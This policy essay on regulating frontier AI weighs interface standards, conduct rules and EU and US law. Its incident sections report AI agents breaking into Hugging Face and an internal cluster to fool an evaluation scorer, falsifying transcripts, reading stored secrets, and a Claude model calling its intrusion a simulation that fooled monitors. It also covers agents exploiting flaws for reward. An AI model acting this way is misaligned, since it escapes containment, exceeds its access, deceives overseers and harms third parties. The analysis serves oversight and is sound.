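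A researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files sent between them. About 700 of the agents took part in the intrusion.

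The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on an impossible task looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and broke into Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. They had misunderstood the scorer, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others.

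OpenAI had several chances to intervene. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) is the source for the June alert in the timeline below, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the source for the July 16 entry.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet |
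| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 to 8 | OpenAI repairs the affected service after an outage, which also deletes the board; agents set up another |
| July 11 and 12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 to 21 | OpenAI notices unusual activity, traces it to the Hugging Face intrusion and discloses its role |

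For almost two months, nearly all the evidence was inside OpenAI. The company's conduct mattered at least as much as the model's design. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

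A regulator who tested only the public product could easily have missed the problem. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions.

The break-in also happened during a safety evaluation. If tests replace rules for the internals, someone has to make sure the tests are safe, and those precautions are part of the developer's internal procedures.

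### Four mandates and one break-in

None of the four interface mandates would have prevented the intrusion, though two of them could have been useful afterward.

| Interface mandate | Would it have prevented the break-in? | Would it have revealed it? | Would it have helped explain it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identification | No | Possibly sooner, if it covered all traffic leaving OpenAI | A little, by pointing to OpenAI |
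| Incident data export | No | Only to others, once OpenAI had noticed | Yes, with gaps |
| Messages between agents | No | No | No |
| Provenance signals | No | No | No |

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions but couldn't tell which model was behind them. An ordinary agent identifier wouldn't have helped. The agents were using other people's credentials and had left the route OpenAI intended for their traffic, so a signature added by the harness would have been missing.

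A signature that OpenAI's network added to all outgoing traffic would have worked better, unless the agents had also taken control of the equipment that added it. Hugging Face could then have called OpenAI by July 16 at the latest. That call might have stopped the last part of the incident, because the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19. No current identity standard requires a company to sign traffic that it doesn't know it is sending.

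A messaging standard wouldn't have applied, because the agents improvised their own channel and all belonged to one company. Provenance signals wouldn't have helped either, because the messages weren't meant for people.

Exported records would have been the most useful of the four, but some of them were false. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were always small, and they made the log show a different action from the one the agent took. A hash chain can't detect this, because the false entry is in the log from the start. An investigator would have to compare OpenAI's log with a record the agents couldn't reach, such as the one Hugging Face kept of its own servers.

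METR also needed much more than an export. It worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, questioned OpenAI's staff, returned twice for better data, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyze the transcripts and run experiments. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own response to the incident, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

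### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Anthropic had trouble finding the incidents even though it had all the records. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on July 30. In August, a fourth incident, from January, turned up in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. A duty to export incident data would not have revealed the fourth incident any sooner, because Anthropic didn't know about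 it for about seven months.

Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown that its models could misbehave this badly. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added one but expects other gaps to remain.

These cases were simpler than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single agent that stuck to its assigned exercise and didn't try to hide what it did. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A rule requiring developers to verify this isolation could therefore have prevented all four, without anyone needing to understand why the models behaved as they did.

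Isolation is less dependable against agents that can break out of it, as OpenAI's did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### AI that builds AI

A developer can use one model to write code, run experiments and prepare training material for the next model. None of this has to cross an interface. Outsiders may learn how far the work has advanced only when the developer releases a product, and by then it may have trained several stronger models that it kept private.

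A model that helps build its successor can also pass on faults. Sabin reports that during one OpenAI training run, an agent exploited a security flaw to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a positive reward. Rewarding such behavior teaches a model to cheat. Human researchers missed the exploit at first, and they would be even less likely to catch it if AI agents wrote the tasks, graded the answers and summarized the results.

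Several proposals would help the US government monitor this work. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's center for testing AI, to track how far AI systems can research and develop new models on their own. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace automated AI development. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would require developers to report confidentially every quarter on how much of their research AI does and how people oversee it, and to report any major change within four business days.

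These reports would need careful definitions. A company could truthfully say that a person approves every experiment, even if one researcher approved 500 in an eight-hour day, at less than a minute each. A regulator would learn much more from the number of experiments per reviewer, and how often reviewers reject them, than from a statement that humans remain in charge.

### Stolen weights

When a thief copies a model's weights, the original keeps working, so every outcome test would give the same result after the theft as before. The thief can run the copy on private servers without the developer's monitoring, identifiers or watermarks, so the first outside sign of the theft may be an attack that uses the copy.

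Preventing the theft depends on how the company protects its computers. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy them in a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits a second, the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. The limit works equally well for any architecture.

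Agents inside the company add to the danger, because they may already have access that an outside thief would have to obtain. Sabin reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on its internal systems. Afterward OpenAI tightened its controls on access to model weights.

A regulator could also test the outcome of a company's security by hiring a skilled team to try to steal the weights. This is a good idea, and better than a checklist of security products. But it tests the company rather than the AI system, and the team would need permission to attack the company's internal network, so the regulator would have to look behind the interface.

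### Hidden objectives

A model has a hidden objective if it pursues something other than what its developer intended while appearing to comply. Behavioral tests can miss a hidden objective because models can often recognize a test.

One of Anthropic's incidents shows how hard it is to establish what a model is trying to do, even from inside the company that developed it. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it believed it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

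Anthropic reached the new view mainly by rerunning the model from chosen points in the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Making the surroundings look more real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

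Anthropic also tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim about a simulation persuaded them too. A search through the training data found no single root cause.

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that a developer with complete access to a model can misjudge its motives for weeks. A regulator that could see only the model's output would probably do worse. The incidents are not proof of secret long-term goals. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI's agents researched ways to alter their transcripts to satisfy a scorer.

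An outside investigator could repeat the rerun experiments without the weights, given the transcripts and permission to run that version of the model. The investigator would need access to the model's internals to compare its behavior with its internal activity or to check what its training had rewarded.

### Rules that reach inside

A rule about internals can govern the model's design, the developer's conduct, or an inspector's access. A design rule would specify how to build or train the model, for example by requiring it to reason in text that people can read. A conduct rule would require certain actions of the developer, such as monitoring its tests. An access rule would let someone other than the developer check. Conduct and access rules don't prescribe an architecture, so most of the argument against freezing the internals of AI systems doesn't apply to them.

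Existing laws and the main bills in Congress consist almost entirely of conduct and access rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

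| Law or bill | Company's conduct | Inspector's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The state receives summaries of risks from internal use |
| EU, Article 55 and its code | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft | The AI Office can demand access to a model, including source code |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations |
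| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meet government safety standards before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also cover the risk that a model used internally evades their oversight. This management-based regulation is stronger than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer still writes the framework, and can easily comply with it if it is vague.

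Article 55 of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce risks that arise from their development as well as their use. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Under the voluntary code of practice, a developer writes a safety and security framework, sets levels of risk it will not accept, and gives the AI Office a report on each model before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks of this kind.

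SB 53 and the EU AI Act both applied to OpenAI in July 2026, but the break-in still happened. It caused far less harm than SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The European Commission couldn't fine developers under Article 55 of the EU law until August 2. Article 55 also imposes its duties on companies that place models on the EU market, so it is less clear how they apply to a research model that never leaves the laboratory. The incident is evidence against relying on frameworks that companies write for themselves, but hardly against stricter rules that no country had tried.

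The stricter bills also have gaps. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the MONITOR Act requires approval before release, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove the intrusion. The SAFE AI Act would do better because government evaluators would test models before internal deployment. Even that could come too late, since the agents set up their first message board during training and attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A definition that covers only deployment might miss both. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version of that bill, is better worded because it defines catastrophic risk to include a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment".

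The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the model itself. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to frontier model development. It would also let CAISI require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. These limits would greatly affect the model's internals without prescribing an architecture.

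The draft would also hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits what happened to Hugging Face fairly well. Its main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, a company that trained a new research model every three months would have finished six.

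ARI explains why regulators need both inspections and tests. A test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer has done nothing about it, while an inspection can show that the developer never ran the test. ARI would have government examiners supervise each large developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the biggest banks. An examiner at OpenAI in June would not have needed a theory of how the model works to ask which tests ran without monitoring and who was following up on the reports of a message board.

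The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, under one proposed framework, a duty to assess models before release binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Five companies is a manageable number, especially compared with the thousands of agents and services an interface regulator would have to deal with.

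### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should apply to large AI developers, whatever models they build. It starts from the difficulty of defining a dangerous model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which became much better at mathematics and coding by using more computation on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

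The operations are also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training data. A covered model might discover a better architecture, which the company could then use to train a new model with much less computing. The new model could be more dangerous than the old one and still fall outside the law.

They would instead cover a company once its annual spending on AI research, or on computing for it, passes some amount. Many of the rules would concern what the company does, such as how it protects its research secrets and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders. They don't claim that this should be the only form of AI regulation, and they leave the substance of the rules open, so their argument fits strict or lenient ones.

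The July incident supports the case for regulating companies according to their spending. A rule triggered by release would have missed the research model, whereas OpenAI would have met any sensible spending threshold for years. The failures that would have been easiest for a regulator to correct, such as unmonitored tests and warnings that didn't reach the right people, were also failures of the company. Congress has partly adopted the idea. Rep. Obernolte's office says the July FRONTIER Act ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development. ARI would require both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year in training costs, which keeps small companies out but brings back the problem of counting operations.

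Spending is a worse guide to danger once many organizations can run a capable model cheaply. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be capable of similar intrusions. A university or a small security company could then run one in a badly isolated test while spending far less than $100 million. The partner that built Anthropic's faulty test environments might not have met that threshold either. A law about large developers could cover such partners indirectly by making the developer responsible for checking them, but it couldn't cover someone who downloads an open model. Interface mandates can apply to anyone who connects an agent to a service, so they and rules for companies complement each other.

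### No agreed standard for safe internals

Supporters of the interface approach can reasonably reply that nobody knows how to write a standard for safe internals. An aircraft regulator can specify how much load a wing must bear, but no equivalent number exists for a model's honesty. A legislature that invented one might make developers optimize for the wrong thing.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, isn't ready to supply such a standard, though it is the most obvious source. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to obtain. The team is now focusing on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. It has made progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already builds monitors on them,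 but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. In the Mythos 5 investigation, interpretability provided only weak evidence that what the model wrote differed from its internal state.

Even a fairly accurate detector would make a poor legal test. Suppose 1 model in 50 has a hidden objective, and a detector flags 90% of those models and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 of the 20 that have a hidden objective, along with 49 that don't. If a law banned every flagged model, nearly three quarters of the banned models would have no hidden objective. Developers would also have a reason to train models until the detector stopped flagging them, which might only teach the models to avoid detection. It would be much more sensible to treat a flag as grounds for closer inspection.

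The reply is therefore strong against design rules but much weaker against rules on conduct and access. A regulator doesn't need a theory of machine honesty to require that developers isolate dangerous tests, monitor them and act on alerts. OpenAI's new procedure is specific enough to inspect. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At present, OpenAI can change this procedure whenever it likes.

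Conduct rules don't fully avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide whether a developer's precautions are adequate for a given model, and Anthropic calls the underlying work "unsettled science". In ARI (2026), a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups asks the government to set binding standards, but it is harder to agree on what the standards should contain than to agree that the government should set them. The first standards would probably have to cover basic matters such as isolation, logging and who can stop a run.

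A rule about conduct can also restrict design. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are useful only if the model reasons in text and the text reflects what it is doing. If a law required this kind of monitoring, developers could no longer adopt an architecture that reasons entirely in numbers, even though the law never mentioned architecture. That restriction may be justified while readable reasoning remains one of the best safeguards available, but a legislature should choose it openly. It would be wiser to require monitoring that can detect specified kinds of misbehavior, and to let inspectors test whether it does, than to write today's method into a statute.

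## Writing interface requirements into law and keeping them current

A statute that prescribes today's message format has the same weakness as one that prescribes today's monitoring method, because both need amending when the technology changes. How hard they are to amend depends on how the standard gained its legal force.

### Five routes into law

Lawmakers can copy a standard into a rule, refer to a dated edition of it, or presume that companies that follow it comply with the law. Government buyers can also require the standard in their contracts, or it can remain voluntary.

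| Route | Who can update it | How fast | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied into a rule | The legislature or agency that wrote the rule | Usually years | Everyone the rule covers |
| Reference to a dated edition | The standards body writes a new edition, but the agency has to adopt it | Usually years | Everyone the rule covers |
| Presumption of compliance | The standards body, with a public authority's approval | Months for the approval, often years for the drafting | Nobody has to use the standard, but everyone covered must meet the legal requirement behind it |
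| Buyer's requirement | The buyer | By the next contract | Suppliers that want the contract |
| Voluntary | The standards body or company that owns it | Weeks to years | Nobody, unless customers or courts expect it |

Copying interface requirements into the law gives companies the most certainty, because one public text contains everything they must do. But that text becomes outdated, as the 1957 list of flight recorder measurements did.

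Referring to a dated edition of a standard isn't much better. US federal agencies may refer only to the edition they have approved, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends its rule. The federal workplace rules on flammable liquids are still based largely on a fire standard from 1969. AI protocols change much faster than fire codes. MCP went through at least five versions in 20 months, or about one every five months, so an agency that needed two years to amend a rule would finish nearly five versions behind.

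A law that refers to "the latest version" of a standard stays current, but it would let the private organization that publishes the standard change the law without any public decision. A company could then break the law overnight without having changed anything.

Buyers can update interface requirements more easily than legislators can. The Air Force can revise its autonomy interface for the next contract without asking Congress, but the revision doesn't affect companies that sell only to airlines. A voluntary standard can also have some legal force, because a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

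### Europe's harmonized standards

The EU relies on the presumption of compliance. Since 1985, its product laws have typically stated essential requirements and left the technical details to "harmonized" standards. According to the European Commission's reply to a complaint about the AI Act, the Commission requests a standard and European standards organizations draft it. The Commission then reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. For AI, the standards organizations are CEN and CENELEC, which formed a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

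After that, the presumption applies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that a company following the standard doesn't comply. A company that complies in another way doesn't get that protection.

The Commission can accept or reject a standard but can't rewrite its technical content. Seven of its officials attend the AI committee as non-voting observers. Once a standard's reference is in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Removing a bad standard's legal effect is therefore fairly easy, but getting a good one takes much longer.

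The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. This probably saves months, but companies should expect an early revision.

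The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, more than three years after the request. It covers the quality management system of an organization that provides AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission's approval therefore took only about three months, and drafting caused most of the delay.

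EN 18286 is also a planning rule for the developer's own procedures, which the interface proposal would not regulate. Of the ten areas in the Commission's request, record-keeping through logs is the closest to an interface, and the standard for it was still in development in October.

The delay left companies facing legal duties without the standards that were supposed to explain them. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk requirements would have started to apply. For sensitive uses such as hiring, it postponed them by 16 months. Its preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to member states' delay in setting up national authorities.

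Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't change those demands. The delay was still worthwhile if the standards arrive, but fixed dates don't guarantee that they will.

The Commission originally proposed starting the duties a set number of months after it confirmed that the necessary support was available, with the current dates as a backstop. Legislators preferred fixed dates. A floating date rewards companies for slow drafting, because their experts sit on the drafting committees, but the backstop would have limited how much they could gain. The Commission's design was better for an interface standard, because a duty achieves very little without a common format.

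### Who answers for the text

Giving a private standard legal force also raises the question of who wrote it. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI committee, and asked for the affiliations of its experts. The European Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing those affiliations. The Commission defends the system by pointing to its own checks before and after drafting, including a review of all the draft AI standards by about a dozen officials in February 2025.

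Those checks may catch a clause that contradicts the Act, but they are less likely to catch a choice that complies with it while favoring one company's product, such as a log format that only that company's software can produce cheaply. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to improve transparency on November 27, 2026. Publishing the affiliations would be an easy first step.

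Codes of practice are quicker to write, and the one on marking AI content took about seven months. But following a code doesn't create a presumption of compliance, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve these codes through binding legal acts. By October, the Commission hadn't requested harmonized standards for general-purpose models, and it points developers to the code of practice for those models instead.

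### Who writes AI interface standards

In the US, the government mostly supports standards that companies write. NIST's CAISI launched an initiative for agents on February 17, 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its three parts: industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) added principles for agent identity, which, like the initiative, do not bind companies.

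The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also work on AI.

| Organization | Finished or in use | Still in progress in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IETF | Signed web requests and OAuth token exchange | Web Bot Auth, publishers' preferences about AI, delegation between companies |
| W3C | Verifiable credentials, a general format for signed claims | Agent protocols, in community groups whose reports aren't official standards |
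| Linux Foundation | MCP and A2A, which keep changing | The SAFE incident exchange |
| ISO | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organization | A standard for AI system logs, developed with the European committee |
| NIST | No interface standard of its own | Guidance on agents' identity and security |

Most of the finished standards cover management or are general ones that engineers wrote for other purposes. The parts specific to agents are drafts or protocols that change several times a year. International standards also don't always fit a particular law. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 didn't match the AI Act, so Europe needed EN 18286.

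*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C than one might expect. Similar-sounding projects can complement each other, as two IETF groups, AIPREF and Web Bot Auth, show. AIPREF is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may use their content, for example for training. A newspaper could use AIPREF's work to refuse training and Web Bot Auth's to recognize an automated visitor, but neither would show whether the company behind the visitor had complied with the refusal.

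Competing drafts more often overlap on how agents find each other and prove what they are allowed to do, so a legislature would still have to choose among them.

### Yoo's case for voluntary standards

Yoo says the law should not interfere with that choice. In Yoo's account, one company supplies the data for an AI system, another trains a model, a third adapts it and a fourth sells the product. Standards specify each company's tasks, the data it will receive and how the others will respond in a given situation. Without them, Yoo argues, a single company would have to provide the entire system.

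Standards also give companies and regulators something to measure systems against. Yoo expects that systems will need to be evaluated both before release and again afterward, because complex systems behave in ways that appear only when many people use them.

On this view, the standards should stay voluntary so that users can choose among competing ones and standards bodies can revise them as technology changes. Yoo adds that private bodies have more technical expertise than governments and can get their standards adopted worldwide more easily. Yoo admits that companies may capture the process or compete by lowering standards, but argues that government standards have the same problems.

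Yoo argues that a good standard would cover more than interfaces. It would also include performance requirements, validation methods, protection against attacks and a stated level of acceptable risk. Developers would have to disclose where their training data came from, how accurate and recent it is, and how much of it is synthetic, or computer-generated. These disclosures concern a model's internals, and a company that adapts the model needs them because a model is much less reliable outside the range of its training data. For example, the property company Zillow lost more than $1 billion on a program that used an algorithm to buy houses, after the pandemic had changed the housing market.

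Yoo's example of a good standard is one for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE. It lists 23 attributes that people can verify by inspection and six more that they can demonstrate only through real-world use.

Voluntary standards fit poorly with the proposal for disclosure, because developers with the most to hide have the least reason to adopt them. California has required developers to disclose information about their training data since January 2026. Yoo sees this law as a step in the right direction but wants someone to check whether its benefits justify the burden. xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it takes trade secrets and compels speech.

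The evidence that private standards are better also has limits. Yoo cites work on compatibility in broadcasting and on high-tech markets, where companies gain customers when their products work together, but companies gain much less from a standard that makes their failures public.

### Where voluntary adoption fails

Yoo relies heavily on liability. The company selling the final product bears most of the legal risk, so it demands reliable parts from its suppliers. This works fairly well for customers who notice the harm and can prove it, but less well for outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI covering its agents' behavior and at first couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it.

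Suppose that exporting incident data would cost an agent company 2 million euros a year and prevent 6 million euros of losses, only 1 million of which would have been its own. The company would lose 1 million by adopting the standard, although society as a whole would gain 4 million. Making the standard more flexible would not change that calculation, but a mandate would, and a subsidy might.

The need for near-universal adoption is a separate reason for a mandate, though it doesn't always justify one. Car radios were the extreme case, since the first buyer got no benefit. MCP spread quickly without a mandate because a company that published a server could immediately reach agents that already used the protocol. A mandate for MCP would add little adoption and would make the protocol harder to change.

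Of the four interfaces, incident data has the strongest case for a mandate, because most of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. The case is also good for requiring platforms to preserve provenance signals, which help readers but may not increase the platform's revenue. Messaging formats need a mandate least, because companies already want their agents to work with others. Platforms, by contrast, may gain by refusing access.

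### Barring states from regulating model design

In the US, Congress also has to decide how far states may regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The ban covered state requirements on design, performance and documentation, with an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, but Congress has not passed such a law.

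A ban limited to design rules would fit the interface proposal, but the House text was much broader. Its coverage of performance would have stopped states from setting the outcome standards that are supposed to replace rules for internals, and its coverage of documentation would have threatened incident reporting.

Even a narrow ban would cause disputes about which requirements count as design rules. California requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images. The state could call this a rule about output, while a developer could call it a design rule because the generator has to add the disclosure. Courts would have to decide this for each requirement, unless Congress named the permitted interfaces in the statute.

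The usual argument for a single national rule, that companies can't follow 50 different ones, is strongest for interfaces, because 50 incident formats would defeat the purpose of having a format. It is weaker for conduct, because a developer that isolates dangerous tests to satisfy the strictest state has probably satisfied the others too. Congress could sensibly require one incident form nationwide and let California and New York keep their own deadlines. Blocking state rules on developers' conduct before a federal rule exists would leave a gap where the interface mandates are weakest.

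### Enforcement

A conformance test is the cheapest way to enforce an interface mandate. A regulator can send a company's system a few hundred sample messages, including some with expired signatures or missing fields, and use software to check the replies. But standards often contain options, so two systems can both pass and still fail to communicate because their developers chose different ones. The regulator should therefore also test whether systems can communicate with each other. It should repeat the tests on the live service without warning, since a company can switch a feature off after passing.

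Penalties are slower. The EU's AI Office can impose fines over the AI systems it supervises, or order companies to withdraw or recall them. When national authorities ask it to act, the Omnibus gives it up to four months to say whether it will. That is reasonable for a missing watermark but too slow to help during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted two days. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

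Services can enforce some standards themselves by refusing non-compliant systems. Shops that accept payment cards follow a private security standard, PCI DSS, because their contracts require it and they could lose the ability to take cards. A hotel chain could reject bookings from AI agents whose messages leave out the total price. Refusal takes effect immediately and reaches foreign companies that a regulator can't fine. It can't make companies file incident reports, because a missing report gives the service nothing to refuse. It also gives large services the power to exclude competitors, so a law that relies on it needs an appeal procedure.

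### Models with no operator to hold responsible

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or see who runs them. It therefore couldn't comply with a law requiring it to sign an agent's requests or export the agent's logs.

The duty should instead fall on whoever operates the agent. This works for most interface mandates because the harness produces the identifiers, messages and logs, and can do so with any model. A travel company that builds its booking agent on an open model can meet the same requirements as one that rents a closed model. Text watermarks are the exception, since a lasting mark has to be in the weights.

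The operator may also be a person with a computer at home. Regulators could exempt people who run agents only for themselves, and rely instead on deposits and spending limits at the services the agents use. Many users of large open models rent computing power from a cloud company, which a regulator can find. A rule could require such a company to offer signing and logging by default when it sells a ready-made agent, though the company can't know what every customer runs on a rented machine.

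The EU faced the same problem when the Omnibus banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and others that foreseeably do it and lack adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, providers that keep control of a system, for example by offering it through a website, should do more because they can monitor misuse. When someone gets around the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures have to be reasonable for the way it released the system, including as open source. The preamble lists filtering training data and teaching a model to refuse as possible safeguards, but requires neither. This is a sensible way to regulate an outcome without fixing the method in law. It doesn't solve the problem of copies that nobody controls, for which the law has to be enforced against the people who misuse them.

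### Deciding whether an interface is ready

A regulator could work through the following steps before requiring an interface standard:

1. Find out who benefits from adoption. If the companies that adopt the standard keep most of the benefit, leave it voluntary.
2. Check that the standard has a final text, at least two independent implementations that work together, and about a year of use at scale.
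3. Write a conformance test that an outsider can run.
4. Choose the smallest group of companies whose compliance would solve most of the problem.
5. Put the required function in the law, and give companies that follow the technical standard a presumption of compliance.
6. Decide who approves new versions, how long old ones remain valid, and when the legislature must review the duty.

A rule could require large operators to sign every web request their agents make. Suppose a hotel receives 1,000 requests in one company's name, of which the company signed 900. Of the other 100, 80 are genuine and 20 come from impostors. To stop the impostors, the hotel would have to reject all 100, including the 80 from real customers. If the company signed everything, the hotel could reject unsigned requests without turning away any of the company's real customers. The rule passes the first step because hotels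 would get much of that benefit, and operators that now sign only some requests evidently don't find it worth the trouble to sign the rest.

Web Bot Auth fails the second. Several companies already use it, but it is still a draft with no way to revoke a stolen key.

The third and fourth steps are easy. An inspector could set up ordinary-looking websites, have the agent send them 3,000 requests, and count the unsigned ones. If every request were signed, the inspector could be 95% confident that the operator leaves fewer than 1 request in 1,000 unsigned. The rule could cover only operators with more than a million monthly users, which would exempt people running their own agents.

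For the fifth step, the law would require a signature that lets any site verify the operator. When the agent spends money, the signature would also have to cover the details of the purchase. The law wouldn't mention Web Bot Auth, but a public authority could recognize it as one way to comply once the protocol is finished, and could recognize a better protocol if one appeared. For the sixth step, the authority might have 90 days to accept or reject each new version, and the previous version might stay valid for 18 months to give small sites time to update.

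A legislature could pass this law now and have the duty take effect 12 months after the authority recognizes a finished standard. If no standard is finished by a set date, perhaps the end of 2028, the law should require the authority to choose a published method itself, so that operators gain little by delaying the draft.
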